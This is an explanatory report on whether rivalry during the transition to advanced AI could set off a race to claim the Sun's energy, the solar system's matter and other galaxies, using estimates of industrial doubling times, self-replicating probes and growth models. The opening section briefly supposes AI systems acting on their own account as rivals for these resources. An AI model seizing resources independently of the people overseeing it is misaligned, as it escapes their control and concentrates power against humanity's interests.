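# Would competition at the transition to advanced AI start a race to claim space?

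## What is a cosmic land grab, and why link it to AI?

A cosmic land grab is a rush by rivals to take lasting control of unclaimed energy and matter beyond Earth. The rivals could be states, companies or AI systems acting on their own account. No one can mount such a rush today, because an outpost in space can grow only as fast as people build equipment on Earth and launch it. Advanced AI might remove that limit. Robots able to mine and refine materials and build more robots could turn a small foothold on the Moon or an asteroid into an industry larger than Earth's, and whoever started first might end up with most of the available resources.

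Sunlight makes up most of what could be claimed. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or roughly one part in 2.2 billion. Nearly all the rest escapes unused. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give Earth's share as "around two-billionths", which is about four times too high, though the error doesn't affect their argument. The paper also puts humanity's energy production at roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the Sun's full output is some twenty trillion times what people now generate.

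### What there is to claim

Near Earth, the main prizes are minerals and a limited number of good positions. The most useful orbits can hold only so many satellites, and the United States and China are competing to reach the Moon's south pole. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, argues that reaching such places first can bring influence over who later has access to them and who uses their resources. These prizes are tiny compared with the Sun's energy output, and they matter to the larger question mainly as precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to settle rights over asteroid mining soon, and think those decisions could shape the rules for far bigger uses of space.

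The energy and matter of the whole solar system are a far larger prize. An actor could collect the energy with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. Even a partial swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would gather about two million times as much as falls on Earth. Asteroids, moons or planets would supply the building material. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats control of the solar system as the second of three contests, after control of Earth and before control of the galaxy.

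Beyond the solar system, MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion galaxies within possible reach, each with around 100 billion stars. Self-replicating probes could go in place of people. Such a spacecraft could build copies of itself, and other industry, from material at its destination. *Space governance*, a problem profile from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, compares these probes to an acorn, which turns soil and sunlight into an oak that drops more acorns. The energy needed to send them looks small beside what a Dyson swarm would supply. Accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take, at the theoretical minimum, about fourteen seconds of the Sun's output, based on the figure above. That minimum leaves out losses at launch and the harder problem of slowing down on arrival.

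An actor might have different reasons for rushing to claim resources inside the solar system and beyond it. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, describes both. Inside the solar system, a billionfold gain in energy could let one country or company turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority over its neighbours. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so how they are first divided could shape the very distant future even if it changes nothing on Earth for centuries.

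### Claiming without a court

On Earth, courts and police back a landowner against intruders, but space has no equivalent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate celestial bodies, but it set up no institution that could stop them. A claim in space might mean a legal right that other parties recognise, physical occupation, or the ability to stop, destroy or outlast anyone else who tries to use what is claimed.

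Legal title, occupation and the ability to exclude others can easily exist without one another. A government could grant title to an asteroid that none of its citizens can reach. A mining company could have machines on that asteroid but no means to keep a competitor's off. A country that controlled access to orbit might shut its rivals out of places where it had built nothing. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, announced a podcast discussion of a present-day version of this last case: whether the United States could use its dominance in rocket launches to "pull up the ladder" and lock other countries out of space. Lasting control depends on the ability to exclude. Legal title and occupation help to the extent that they make exclusion easier, for instance by persuading third parties to respect the holder's position or defend it.

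Companies can hold territory that their governments have promised not to take. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares today's launch firms with the European East India Companies. It describes how firms at a frontier can gain market power, exploit legal ambiguity, and blur the line between public and private authority.

The simplest rule for dividing unowned things is that the first to arrive owns them. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) sets out the economics of this rule. The rule assigns ownership clearly and makes disputes easy to settle, but it encourages wasted effort. If two riders race for the same tract of land, the loser gains nothing from the ride. Less effort is wasted if each knows how fast the other is, since the slower rider then stays at home. The rule can still be efficient if society gains more from bringing the land into use than it loses on the race.

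Neither consolation applies well to space. Rivals in the middle of a technological upheaval may have a poor idea of one another's speed. The Sun will also shine for billions of years, so using its light a decade sooner adds only a minute fraction to the total. Haste therefore brings very little benefit to everyone together, though it might greatly benefit a single actor who fears coming second.

### What AI would change

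The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do most cognitive work and then, through robots, most physical work. It could include an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress that results when AI systems do the AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for one on a difference in growth rates. In March 2025, they estimated that the research labour AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year (2.5-fold from additional computing hardware and tenfold from running models more efficiently), while human research effort was growing about 4% a year. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers do, total research effort must start to grow at roughly AI's pace.

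In their model, a century's worth of technological progress happens in ten years if total research effort rises about 600-fold over the decade, which is slightly less than doubling every year. Their cautious scenario gives a ten-millionfold rise, even though it assumes that power shortages have already stopped the growth of the largest training runs and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. The model's weak point is its assumption that more thinking can substitute for laboratories, since research also needs equipment and experiments that take time. To allow for this, they raise the required increase by another factor of ten, which they assume rather than measure. The cautious scenario still exceeds that higher requirement by a very wide margin.

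Filling the solar system with machines would require an industrial explosion as well as better technology. An industrial explosion is the rapid growth of physical production once robots and factories can build more robots and factories with little human labour. At present, a company that buys more machines soon runs short of people to work with them. If robots can do that work, the shortage no longer limits growth, and industry can keep using its output to expand.

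The growth of a self-expanding industry is usually measured by its doubling time, which is how long it takes to double in size. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy would double roughly once a year. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do.) Binder also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, so the first step of the sequence is already under way.

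Humanity's energy production would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's entire output. An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, so it would take about a thousand years to reach that level. One that doubled every year would take 44 years, and today's states and companies might still exist by then. These estimates assume that energy use rises in step with economic output and that growth continues at the same rate off Earth, which nobody has shown.

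### One power or several

A race requires at least two competitors, so much depends on who holds power after the AI transition. The outcome is multipolar if several independent actors hold comparable power and unipolar if one actor dominates. The usual route to a unipolar outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies the term to whichever state or company controls sufficiently powerful AI, and gives military force as one way to use the lead. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology able to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

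A related concept is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful AI might too. A moral code that everyone follows because its followers treat one another better and can detect cheats might also qualify. A singleton may contain many people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does.

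Under this definition, a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, because it could not rule out a challenge from them. A state that prevailed on Earth could therefore still lose its supremacy in space. Rivals could also create a singleton without conquest, by binding themselves to a treaty with real powers of enforcement.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. A singleton can solve coordination problems that independent powers cannot, and one of his examples is a race to colonise space. But he concedes that if a singleton goes bad, there is no other society left to compete with it, shelter its refugees or show its subjects a better alternative.

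### How the idea reached AI policy

For that example, Bostrom drew on the economist Robin Hanson's 1998 model of uncoordinated colonisation. The model gave rise to the phrase "burning the cosmic commons", which means using resources to expand faster where no one can enforce property rights. Neither Bostrom nor Hanson was writing about the AI of the time. Later writers considered a shorter timescale. An 80,000 Hours profile described a scenario in which probes launched in one short burst settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, carrying the values and institutions their senders chose. The profile calls the case very speculative.

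MacAskill and Moorhouse linked the subject to AI in March 2025 by including races for "offworld resources" among the grand challenges of an intelligence explosion. They use "grand challenges" to mean developments that could significantly change the value of present and future life. Their argument about the solar system begins with Russia, which grew from a regional power in the mid-1500s to an empire by 1900. Its territory expanded fifty-fold, partly thanks to better military technology, and they attribute much of the modern state's strength to that land. A country or company that took space resources first could do the same on a larger scale, coming to dominate the others without attacking them or even making them poorer in absolute terms.

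Russia's expansion is good evidence that a state can keep territory after losing the advantage that won it, since Russia kept most of its land through revolutions and changes of regime. It is weaker evidence about how space would be claimed, because Russia expanded over more than three centuries and against people who already lived there, whereas a land grab in space depends on fast growth into empty territory.

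A small calculation in the paper, about economic growth in general, shows when a head start would matter. Suppose that two economies follow the same curve, E(t) = exp(tⁿ), and that the leader is c units of time ahead. The leader is then larger by a factor of exp((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ). With n = 2 and c = 1, the factor is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. The factor increases over time only if n is greater than 1, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. If n equals 1, growth is ordinary exponential growth and the leader stays about 2.7 times larger. In either case growth stops at some physical limit, and the follower can then catch up unless the leader has already taken the room it needs to expand.

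Physics also gives reasons to expect an early advantage. Latecomers must climb out of Earth's gravity, while an industry already in space holds what MacAskill and Moorhouse call the "upper ground". Pursuers can do little about interstellar probes that left earlier at close to the speed of light. Settled star systems might also be easy to defend, because attackers must cross huge distances and a cloud of dust would destroy a ship arriving at such speeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion that the first division of the stars would become permanent depends on defense being easy, but they say they know of no standard treatment of that point and that popular accounts of interstellar war assume the opposite.

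MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if a superintelligent AI with good aims would later find a fair way to divide space, some chances to agree will have gone by then. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early rules tend to stay in place. The last significant agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly sixty years.

Uncertainty also gives the United States and China a reason to agree to share. While neither knows which of them will win the race to superintelligence, both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The preference for a guaranteed share assumes that each additional amount of resources is worth less than the one before. An actor that valued a thousand galaxies a thousand times as much as one would be indifferent between the two offers.

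### What a land grab would need

Rivals would race in this way only if they could expand into space with machines that reproduce quickly enough to make the effort worthwhile within a period they care about. Arriving early would also have to give them a larger share that latecomers could not win back. If a second arrival could build next to the first, there would be little reason to hurry.

The actors with the ability must also want the reward, and many might not. Distant galaxies offer nothing to a government that considers only the next few decades, though the same government might care a good deal about a neighbour with a million times its energy supply. Finally, a race requires that no credible agreement prevents it. This condition depends partly on the size of the reward, because the more an early start is worth, the more each side gains by breaking an agreement. Rivals who would all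 rather share may race anyway if they cannot trust each other's promises.

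## How soon could AI-run industry spread into space and launch probes?

How soon a race to claim space could begin depends mostly on how long AI-run industry takes to double, and estimates range from a week to many years.

### How robots could come to build robots

AI would first supply skilled labour. Factories need people who can design parts, order materials, trace faults and repair machines, and training those people takes years. A company could copy an AI system with the same skills onto as many chips as it could buy. While robots were scarce, the AI would tell human workers what to do. Robots would then take over the manual work, including building more robots and running the mines, power stations and chip factories they depend on. From then on, an industry of size N₀ that reinvested its output and doubled in time T would reach N₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. The doubling time matters far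 more than the starting size, since starting a thousand times bigger saves only about ten doublings.

Researchers at Forethought expect the doubling time to shrink as industry passes through several phases. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, describes three: human labour directed by AI, autonomous machines that replicate, and atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects by placing individual atoms. It discusses a case for doubling times of a week. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives figures for much the same phases. It estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories using current technology could then copy themselves about once a year, and very small machines might eventually do so in days or weeks. The last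 estimate is based on experience curves (the steady fall in costs as total production rises) and on comparisons with living things.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also compares industrial growth to the reproduction of living things. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours, and one species of bacterium doubles in less than ten minutes. Industry might even outpace organisms, because evolution cannot accept a large short-term disadvantage in exchange for faster reproduction later. These organisms show that physics allows fast copying, but they are a poor guide to factories, because duckweed floats in water that already contains its nutrients, while a factory on an asteroid must make metal and chips from rock.

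Binder's calculation of a yearly doubling has a firmer basis. It starts from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and uses John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, whereas a fully automated economy could reinvest nearly everything. It would still double in well under two years after allowing for construction delays, and in about 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

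A single robot could pay for itself much sooner. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour recovers its price in six weeks. The whole economy would double more slowly because new robots also need mines, buildings and electricity. Growth would be slower still at the start, and Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. His calculation assumes no new technology, so it probably underestimates growth over several decades, but it also ignores the rising cost of raw materials as the best deposits run out.

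History offers another, rougher guide. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, divides the human past into foraging, farming and industry, with doubling times of about 250,000 years, 1,000 years and 15 years. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 67 times as fast as farming. A similar jump would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and neither involved starting up in space.

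### Why many economists expect no such acceleration

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of production tasks to major sectors of the American economy. They found that machines' productivity at given tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation contributes to growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a conversation with the two economists, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

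Even so, they expect AI to speed up growth only gradually because of what they call weak links, which are tasks that production requires and that more of something else cannot replace. Suppose a product takes 100 hours to make, including two hours of programming. If AI does the programming instantly, the product still takes 98 hours. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so by the same logic an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

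The resulting forecasts differ greatly from Forethought's. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's paper suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy is growing at 13% a year by 2040, a rate that would double it in nearly six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

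Economic theory doesn't settle how soon this could happen, because small changes to a model can reverse its result. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms use accumulated data to automate tasks and reinvest in capital. Productivity rises with output, so the growth rate keeps rising and output becomes infinite within a finite time. No real economy can become infinite, so the result means only that growth speeds up until it meets a limit the model leaves out.

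*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a worked example in which AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Moravec's paradox is the observation that gripping and moving things is harder for machines than calculating. The example assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and that computing grows by only about 20% a year. The dates depend heavily on that growth rate. If computing grew 2.5-fold a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for AI hardware, the same model would put the automation of physical work at about 20 years.

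The economists and Binder are also measuring different things. GDP includes teaching, nursing and many other services that people may always want from people, and an industry on Mercury would need none of them. Its stock of machines could double every year while GDP on Earth grew slowly. Weak links in physical production could still slow that industry. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, output can grow twenty-fold before labour runs short, because workers freed from the other tasks can do the remaining one. That argument works better on Earth, where the workers are. Twenty-fold growth is also little more than four doublings, and filling the solar system would take dozens of doublings.

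### Where automation stood in 2026

AI is further along in cognitive work than in physical work. By August 2026, when Binder published his estimate, AI systems were writing most of the code at leading AI companies and had begun to solve long-open problems in mathematics. Binder still judged them some way from doing everything that people can do, and he had failed to automate his own job. Robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and language models could control robot arms and fly drones.

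Researchers disagree about whether the general-purpose methods behind language models will be enough for factories. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) that language models suit the human social world better than the physical one, because they don't learn by sensing and moving. Ellery favours systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. Binder replies in effect that the general-purpose methods are already working for handling objects, and that good hardware has existed for decades without anything clever enough to control it. Recent progress on tasks such as folding laundry supports Binder, although repairing a smelter is much harder.

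Robot production is growing much more slowly than an industrial explosion would require. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output doubles about every three years, on average across types of robot. Most components are not in short supply, except for high-precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately. The supply of reducers limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, and Epoch expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond.

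Present growth also depends on people building factories to meet demand. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) warns against confusing this with growth in which robots make more robots. It calculates that humanoid robots would match the human population in 2050 if their number rose by 73.5% a year from 2025, doubling about every 15 months. Conventional factories could in principle achieve that. A large robot population would therefore not prove that robots could reproduce without people, which they would need to do to fill an uninhabited planet.

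### From a million tonnes to the mass of Mercury

Suppose a seed industry weighs 10⁹ kilograms, or a million tonnes, and grows until it weighs as much as Mercury, 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. That 3.3 × 10¹⁴-fold increase takes about 48 doublings. The growth would take four years if the industry doubled every month, 48 years if it doubled every year, and about 145 years if it doubled every three years, the pace of today's robot production.

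The industry would look small for most of this period. After 24 doublings, half of the total, it would have about one twenty-millionth of Mercury's mass. It would reach a thousandth of the planet's mass only when ten doublings remained. A rival tracking how much material the industry used might see little reason for alarm until near the end.

The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, but several things could lengthen it. One is that machines wear out. An industry that would double every year without wear would take about 17 months to double if its machines lasted five years on average. If they lasted only about 17 months on average, it would not grow at all. Radiation, dust and extreme temperatures make repair harder in space, and any part that robots cannot replace becomes a point of failure.

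Chips would probably be the hardest part to make on site. If they made up a millionth of the industry's mass and all came from Earth, Earth would have to supply about 17 million tonnes of them by the twenty-fourth doubling. Scarce elements could also limit growth, because an industry that needs a rare metal can grow only as fast as it can find more, recycle what it has or change its designs.

Distance also limits how fast industry could grow in space. Trips between planets and asteroids usually take months or years, so an industry spread across several bodies could double every month only if each site made nearly everything it needed. A person on Earth can steer a robot on the Moon with a round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds, but the delay to the asteroid belt is far too long for that, so machines there would have to run themselves.

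### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They were writing about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is likely to arise elsewhere. They wanted to show that a civilisation not much more advanced than ours could send probes to other galaxies. They proposed powering the launches with a Dyson swarm made from Mercury.

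The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the available energy launches material into space, and the rest is used to process the material or is lost. Half of the material can be used to build collectors, which take five years to make and put in place. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power. Power from each new collector then helps to mine material for more.

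The first square kilometre of collectors would deliver about three billion watts. Lifting each kilogram off Mercury takes nine million joules, so a tenth of that power would lift about 33 kilograms a second. Over five years, that is enough material for some 670 square kilometres of collectors. Each five-year cycle multiplies the collecting area several hundred times. In the full calculation, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The average doubling time is about seven months.

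Expansion is this quick in the model because energy is nearly the only limit on growth. Mass drivers, refineries and repair robots are available as soon as there is enough power to run them, with no time spent building them. If that machinery doubled only once a year, as in Binder's estimate, the same expansion in collecting area would take about 55 years. With Forethought's weekly doublings, the five-year processing time would instead be far too long.

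Waste heat looks like a more serious problem. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The plan uses nine times as much energy for processing and losses. If all of that became heat at the planet during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate it away, more than twice as hot as the Sun's surface. Moving the processing into orbit would help, but even if the heat released on the planet were only a hundredth of the lifting energy, the surface would reach about 2,400 kelvin, hot enough to melt iron. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core but do not include heat in their model. Builders would need radiators with a far larger area than the planet's surface, or much more time.

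But they might not need the whole planet. The paper calculates the material needed for reflectors half a millimetre thick, though it predicts that real ones would be mostly film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame. Film that thin around the whole Sun would weigh about a thousandth as much as Mercury. Needing so much less material would cut ten doublings from the schedule and avoid most of the heat. Rivals could therefore fight over the Sun's energy well before anyone could dismantle a planet.

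### Launching probes at every reachable galaxy

Once the swarm exists, coilguns or lasers launch the probes, converting half of the energy into the probes' motion. Each probe's working part is a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this mass by comparison with natural seeds, such as a one-gram acorn. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas that assumed little beyond the technology of its time.

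A probe must also stop when it arrives, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that most would brake with rockets. The fuel required rises steeply with speed. A 30-gram replicator that brakes with nuclear fission needs about 31 tonnes at launch to travel at half the speed of light, but 32 million tonnes to travel at 80% of the speed of light. Each type of rocket therefore suits a particular speed. The table gives the four cases they worked out, with times calculated as if the whole swarm did nothing else.

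| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Energy of all probes (joules) | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
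| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 9.0 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for very distant targets. The 24-minute figure for these probes is about a hundred times the theoretical minimum of fourteen seconds given earlier for 10 billion of them, because it includes energy losses and forty probes per galaxy.

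The six hours in the title depend on the tiny replicator, which no one knows how to build. But a land grab could begin with nearby stars instead of every galaxy. Sending one 500-tonne replicator at half the speed of light would take about two minutes of the swarm's output, so 10,000 of them could leave in about two weeks. Each would weigh nearly 600 million tonnes at launch, almost all of it fuel for stopping, and the paper includes no design for a launcher that could handle that load.

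Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through rises exponentially with the density of such grains. They calculate about 31 per galaxy and round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the same formula would require about 700 trillion. Dust is also much thicker inside the Milky Way, so direct launches from the Sun might fail. The paper suggests staging posts a few thousand parsecs outside our galaxy, which would delay departure for other galaxies by at least ten thousand years. That delay is negligible on a cosmic scale, but far longer than the six hours in the paper's title.

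Uranium would also be limited, since the fission probes would use about a third of all the uranium-235 that Mercury probably contains. The paper makes a good case that a quick launch is physically possible. It does not establish when people will be able to build the machines, and it describes self-replicating machines and AI as expected at some point in "the next few millennia".

### What engineers have built so far

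No one has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and the closest work is on separate parts of one. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) argues that a self-copying machine needs two basic components, motors to move things and electronics to control them, and that a factory able to make both from local material could make any other robot.

Ellery's group has 3D-printed a working prototype electric motor, though it has wound coils and needed some assembly by hand. The group has also deposited molten aluminium directly on silicone plastic, a step towards printing metal and insulation together, and used a printed motor and gears to move two hinged panels in a simple demonstration of self-assembly. The electronics are less advanced. Ellery wants to print vacuum tubes from nickel, tungsten, glass and a few other materials instead of using silicon chips, which need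 extremely clean and complicated factories. By 2022 the group had not printed the tubes.

Vacuum tubes would make copying easier but computing much harder. A modern AI chip has around a hundred billion transistors, and the same number of one-gram tubes would weigh 100,000 tonnes. Ellery proposes analogue circuits that imitate neural networks and need far fewer parts, but nobody has shown that such circuits could run an AI able to manage a factory. The first generation of space industry would more likely import its chips from Earth.

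In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used a spreadsheet model to estimate how little equipment could start a growing industry on the Moon. An earlier NASA study had proposed landing a self-copying factory of about 100 tonnes. Metzger's team starts with 7.7 tonnes of diggers, refineries, 3D printers and humanoid robots that people steer from Earth. These machines can't copy themselves, but they can make a cruder second generation, which is 2.5 times heavier for the same work because it uses poor alloys. Later generations improve until, by the sixth, everything is made on the Moon. Computer chips are the last parts to be made there, in the fifth generation.

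In the slower version of the plan, rockets land 12 tonnes over about 20 years and the industry grows to 156 tonnes. In a faster version, rockets land 41 tonnes and the industry ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots. Growing from 7.7 to 40,000 tonnes takes about twelve doublings, so even if the faster version also took 20 years, the mass of equipment would double about every 20 months. A 41-tonne seed would need about 63 doublings to match the mass of Mercury, 15 more than the million-tonne seed.

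Metzger and colleagues found that growth depends heavily on the speed of the 3D printers. Their main case assumes 0.5 kilograms an hour, while commercial machines at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At the lower speed, each generation would need up to ten years to build the next, though casting parts in moulds might solve this. The final industry is also less than a tenth as large if solar power is available for 40% of each lunar month instead of 70%. If lunar industry never makes its own chips, the mass that rockets must deliver grows exponentially.

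These results come from a spreadsheet, and the estimate leaves out the cost of developing the robots and employing people to steer them. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) puts the cost of a lunar outpost plus the development of the industry's hardware at under 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station. If that is roughly right, several governments could each afford a seed alone. They would still need robots that can work with little help, which advanced AI might provide.

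### When probes could leave, and how far they could spread

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), independent researcher Sergey Ivliev gives one of the few explicit timelines. Ivliev defines autonomous AI-cosmoindustry as the point at which machines can maintain and extend industry beyond their home planet with little human involvement. It requires AI that can plan for decades, robots that build and repair, use of local materials, manufacture of important parts, durable computers, and the ability to send probes to nearby stars. Ivliev thinks humanity might get there in roughly 50 to 200 years. Companies are planning orbital data centres and there are prototypes for using lunar and Martian material, but no system can copy or repair itself away from Earth without supplies. Ivliev acknowledges that the range is a guess, and it isn't based on a growth model.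 If industry began doubling every year in the 2030s, it would probably reach this point sooner than Ivliev estimates.

Ivliev's probes are much less demanding than those for other galaxies. Each weighs 10 kilograms, and accelerating it to 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. Sending one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems he counts within 100 light years would take less than a thousandth of the energy humanity produces in a year, before losses. So an actor could send the first probes without a Dyson swarm, and perhaps before anyone controlled much of the solar system. The furthest would take 10,000 years to arrive. Ivliev expects the senders to limit each successful probe to two or three copies, for safety. Such a slow, quiet spread would be closer to making backups than to seizing territory, though a rival might not be able to tell which the sender intended.

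Given enough time, even slow probes can travel very far. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an article on a spaceflight blog, describes a 1970s argument that probes at a tenth of light speed could spread through our galaxy in about 650,000 years. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, extends this argument to the whole universe. His model has three inputs: how often a galaxy produces a wave of self-spreading machines (λ), how fast the wave moves (u), and when the first waves could start. The full model includes the expansion of space. Without expansion, the expected number of waves to reach or start in a given galaxy after time T would be λT + (π/3)nλu³T⁴, where n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume.

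Suppose waves of expansion could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At a tenth of light speed, they would have filled half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had started one. At close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough. The difference is a factor of a thousand because the volume a wave fills grows with the cube of its speed.

Kipping admits that the model is simple. It treats a whole galaxy as filled the moment a wave begins there, and it assumes that the machines never stop or fail. These simplifications may not matter much over billions of years, but they make the model useless for judging whether a rival ten years behind could catch up. The model also assumes that someone can build the probes. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that nobody knows whether a real machine could survive the journey and copy itself without accumulating errors. Ellery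 proposes error-correcting codes to deal with copying errors, and Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would leave fewer chances for them because it needs only two or three generations of probes.

The absence of visible probes may be evidence about how feasible they are. If self-copying probes were easy to make and civilisations common, Kipping's figures suggest that some should have arrived here long ago. Either civilisations are extremely rare, or they find the probes too hard to build, or they choose not to send them. The first explanation would not prevent humanity from launching its own probes, but the second would mean that the exponential growth in these calculations fails at some point engineers haven't yet identified.

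## Would the first to exploit the solar system keep control of it?

A head start in space would bring lasting control only if the leader kept or enlarged its share while others tried to catch up. Whether it could do so depends on how long the lead is compared with the time industry takes to double in size, and on whether rivals could copy the leader's technology or contest its claims.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers the broader question of whether the country that leads in AI could become so much larger than everyone else that it gained a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. One of his arguments rests on accelerating growth and the other on unclaimed resources, and he describes both as tentative.

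### Growth that feeds on itself

Davidson thinks that once an economy can turn its output into more labour, its growth rate will rise as it gets bigger. He represents this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. The formula follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate equals k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

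Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40 and do not trade. The larger one's output becomes infinite at t = 1/(60k). By then the smaller one's has reached 40/(1 − 40/60) = 120, only three times its starting size. The larger economy's share of their combined output rises from 60% at the start to 67% halfway to that time and 86% nine-tenths of the way there.

No real economy can become infinite, so it matters how much the leader must grow before it dominates. In this example, the leader holds 99% of total output once it has grown about 200-fold. If the economies started at 51 and 49, the leader would need to grow about 2,400-fold. Humanity's energy production could rise about 10,000-fold before it matched the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use rises in step with output, then under this formula a leader could dominate the world economy before it needs space.

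Growth would have to become very fast for this to happen. Davidson considers a leader whose output is 50% larger than its rival's. If both grow 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times its rival's. The argument fails if weak links keep growth slow, as Jones and Tonetti expect.

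### Trade and copying

The formula treats each economy as closed, but countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded with one another but not with the United States, then under the formula their combined output would become infinite by the time American output had grown by half. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

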